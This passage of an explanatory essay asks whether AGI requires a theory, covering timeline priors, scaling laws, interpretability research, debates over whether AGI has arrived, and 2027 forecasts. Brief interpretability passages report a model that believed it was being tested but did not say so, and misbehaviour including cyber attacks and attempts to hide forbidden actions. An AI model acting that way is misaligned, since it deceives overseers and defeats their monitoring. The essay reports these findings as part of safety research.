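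That overall estimate includes an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Decades of failure are strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who expected quick success. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, there was an 82% chance of failing for 64 years even if AGI is possible, so the 10% rises only to about 12%. With Laplace's even odds for the first year, the chance of failing that long if AGI is possible was 1 in 65, and the same record would raise the 10% to 88%.

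The weakest part of the method is the first-year chance. Moving it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the simplest estimate for 2036 from about 1% to 9%, and Davidson admits the choice is highly subjective. A reader commenting on the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial whose probability we could use to judge later ones.

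The assumption that every year has the same unknown chance of success is also unrealistic. If AGI needs ten insights in order, the chance is practically zero in the first year and rises as researchers find them. Davidson tested versions with several steps and found lower chances in the early decades but similar ones for 2036, because those versions assume nothing about how many steps researchers had completed by 2020.

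The method doesn't count partial success, so its estimate falls with each year without AGI, however much AI improves. If 2026 counts as another failure, there have been 71, and Laplace's rule now gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 20%. Davidson left out evidence of progress on purpose, to find a starting estimate that other evidence could then change. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much research people were doing and whether they had built AGI yet.

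## Whether the AI of 2026 settles the question

Davidson's isolated observer knows only that nobody has built AGI. Anyone who can examine today's AI systems has much better evidence about premise 1, the claim that building AGI requires certain laws. Developers have built very capable systems with little theory to guide them. Whether this refutes premise 1 depends on whether these systems, or later ones built the same way, are AGI.

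### A law found by measurement

The nearest thing AI developers have to a law of intelligence is a curve fitted to experiments. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted their results to the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

- *L* is the loss, or average prediction error.
- *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from.
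- *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The fit put it at 1.69.
- The other fitted constants were *A* = 406, *B* = 411, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. This raises the typical probability the model gives the correct token from about 14% to 16%. Developers use such formulas to decide how to divide a budget between weights and data before they spend it.

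No one has derived the constants from theory. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the published results in 2024, they estimated *E* at about 1.82, slightly above the loss that the original formula predicts for the larger model. Whether the formula allows such a model therefore depends on which of two reasonable fits is used.

The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after this first stage of training. But he points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Each fit also applies to only one family of designs, so it cannot predict when somebody will find a better one.

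### The beginnings of a theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about theory but call present understanding "primitive". They write that developers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Nobody knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents.

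They do have some partial successes, one of which concerns the step size in gradient descent. In the earlier one-weight example, where the error was (2*w* − 6)², a step size of 0.1 brought the weight quickly towards its best value, 3. With a step size of 0.25, the weight would bounce between 1 and 5 for ever, and with anything larger it would move further away each time. In general, gradient descent on a curve of this shape is stable only if the curvature (8 here) is less than 2 divided by the step size.

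Large networks have a much more complicated error surface, but when researchers use all the training data for each step, the surface's greatest curvature typically climbs to about 2 divided by the step size and stays there. Theorists can explain in some detail why it stops at that value, but not yet why it climbs in realistic networks.

Some progress on the exponents has come from the statistics of language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text.

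A rough argument suggests why these could be enough. Suppose the correlation between tokens *n* places apart shrinks as 1/*n*. Random noise in a sample of *D* tokens shrinks as 1/√*D*, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about √*D*. With a million tokens of data, it could use about a thousand tokens of context, and with a hundred times as much data, it could use ten times as much context. The drop in loss then depends on how much the extra context improves the model's predictions.

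Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions closely matched measurements on small models of two designs, trained on two collections of text. Their work does derive a scaling exponent, but only for the case where data is the limiting factor.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory to answer ten open questions of this kind within a decade. Capable people have already tried for decades, but Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually take that long. Researchers can also record every weight at every step, so the difficulty is complexity, not hidden evidence. Such a difficulty looks like a soft limit. The theory they have in mind would describe training through broad statistics. An engineer might be able to use it to forecast how well an unbuilt model will predict text and still not know whether the model will be generally intelligent.

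### Reading a trained network

Another way to get a theory is to take a trained model apart. Anthropic publishes this work in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally". The team's long-term aim was to understand these networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact.

In December the team announced that it would now favour research likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were becoming useful enough for monitoring. Another was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to have a way to check them. Google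 DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that is useful though incomplete. The team trains one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked its findings by other methods.

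Some researchers think the full project was abandoned too early. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the roles neurons play in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found under 2% of neurons interpretable. He thinks researchers mistook ordinary growth for tangling. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase looks unrelated to the first letters unless one has watched the neuron develop.

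A companion paper from his company Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds neurons easy to describe and predict. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. It is unknown whether this holds for the leading companies' private designs.

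Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, a list of what each neuron does is not yet a theory. Jonas and Kording had a perfect map of a chip's transistors and still could not work out how it ran a program. Reading descriptions of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons, at one minute each, would take nearly 14 working years.

### Has AGI arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in February 2026 that AGI is here by reasonable standards. If they are right, people have built AGI without a general theory, and premise 1 is true only in the weak sense that they needed a recipe.

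Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the criteria of people who use the common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can still recognise clear cases. They insist on judging machines as we judge each other, by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside. By that standard, they say, we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have provided.

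They deny that general intelligence requires a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Nor do they think it requires initiative, since the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. They also argue that models are not less intelligent for learning from far more data than children do, just as a chess master who took ten years to learn is no worse than one who reached the same strength in a year.

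The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues shift their definition by first measuring machines against what humans can do and then calling it biased to count human tasks that involve moving a body. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the Oracle comparison does not answer this objection. Whether AI models show this kind of initiative has since become harder to judge. The recent misbehaviour Lindsey mentions includes cyber attacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, which at least go beyond answering questions.

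Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence. In principle, a big enough table listing a reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. For conversations of just 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries. Maudlin accepts that such a table could never exist but says this doesn't affect his objection.

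His objection is good if intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, but it has little bearing on premise 1 if AGI is defined by what a machine can do. It does point to a practical problem, since a machine could pass many tests by methods that fail elsewhere.

The research agents whose papers fell short, largely through poor judgement, do not clearly support either side. Most people could not write an acceptable paper either, and they are generally intelligent. But a doctoral student who gave up on an approach too early would usually learn to do better over the following years, and a six-day trial cannot show whether an agent would. Since AGI must be able to *learn* essentially any human task, this uncertainty about learning seems a better reason for doubt than the lack of a body.

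### What might be missing

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that models depend on people to do the hard part. People choose the problem, the training data, the network's design and the measure of success, and the model then only adjusts numbers. He thinks models therefore can't handle problems that nobody has clearly defined or that need an insight.

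Roitblat's example of an insight problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. They cannot, and one can prove this without trying arrangement after arrangement. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one of each. He wrote that models could repeat such insights from their training data but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer.

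Results from 2026 refute that claim, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with an arrangement of points nobody had thought of, and Claude supplied a crucial step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that new proofs were still appearing quickly and that Google's models were producing them too.

The claim about who frames the problem has held up better, because Erdős and Riemann had already framed those two problems and agents have done much worse on open-ended research. But the gap is narrowing, as agents now make some of the choices on Roitblat's list, such as how to adjust the weights during training. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time on problems that somebody else framed.

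Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, identifies 23 requirements for general intelligence using evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, which means that a system's words must connect to something other than words. Bakshi argues that requirements at different levels cannot be reduced to one another, so meeting one does not mean meeting the rest, and that scaling alone will therefore never produce AGI.

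The argument draws on Fodor's account of the sciences. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have nothing physical in common that makes them all money, so economics cannot be reduced to physics. But a mint still produces money by purely physical means. In the same way, one training process might meet several of Bakshi's requirements at once, as evolution presumably did, even if none can be defined in terms of another.

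Much of Bakshi's evidence about machines is also old. For example, Bakshi leaves open whether models understand other people's beliefs, citing some studies in which GPT-4 matched or beat adults and others in which models did worse when the questions were reworded. But GPT-4 dates from 2023. Grounding has changed too, because an agent can now write a program, run it and read the error message. This connects its words to something outside them, though it is still far from what a child experiences when handling a cup. Bakshi does offer five predictions with conditions that would disprove them, which is more than most arguments of this kind do.

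Neither paper shows that a theory is needed. Roitblat says AGI will take discoveries that are "very difficult to predict", but his example of a past discovery is backpropagation, which is a method rather than a theory. Bakshi lists properties that a system must have, but a system could acquire them without anyone knowing how. Deutsch calls more directly for an explanatory theory. The gaps Roitblat identifies are a reason to think the recipe is incomplete, but they leave open whether people or machines can complete it.

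### Forecasts for 2027

Some forecasters expect the recipe for AGI to be complete very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

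In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their earlier models had given that less than a 4% chance.

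Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. These estimates agree fairly well, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Keeping only the few runs that match a surprising result is also risky, because the surprise may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors.

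Sceptics have questioned the acceleration. In November, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on a combined index of benchmarks had already doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, using the same technique, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents were not good enough then.

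gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similarly ordinary explanation for the speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's falling loss. The company had failed to scale up the first stage of training for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once.

Neither sceptic gives a date for AGI, but their readings imply slower progress than the fastest forecasts. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at that old rate, compared with about 2.9 if the pace doubles again during the year. The difference may be hard to see in noisy benchmark scores. A single speed-up would not entirely refute the forecast either, because the straight-line method assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives 2027.

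### What would change the balance

If models stopped gaining abilities for years while spending and computing power kept rising, that would count against the view that AGI needs no theory. A plateau while investment was falling wouldn't, because the lack of investment could explain it just as well. If computing power grew fourfold a year, five years without progress would mean that a thousandfold increase had brought no new abilities. That would be good evidence that present methods lack something, but much weaker evidence that people could never find it, since neural networks were stuck for longer than five years before 2012.

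Premise 1 would be hard to defend if a system met an agreed standard for AGI while its workings remained unexplained. The premise's defenders would have to accept the standard beforehand, because otherwise either side could change it afterwards. Lifland and colleagues' standard of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks would probably work if people also agreed on the tasks. "Unexplained" needs a test as well, such as whether any theory could have predicted the system's abilities from its design and training data.

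A theory might also come first and lead engineers to an AGI that trial and error had missed. Premise 1 would then look right, but premise 2 would be false if people had found the theory themselves.
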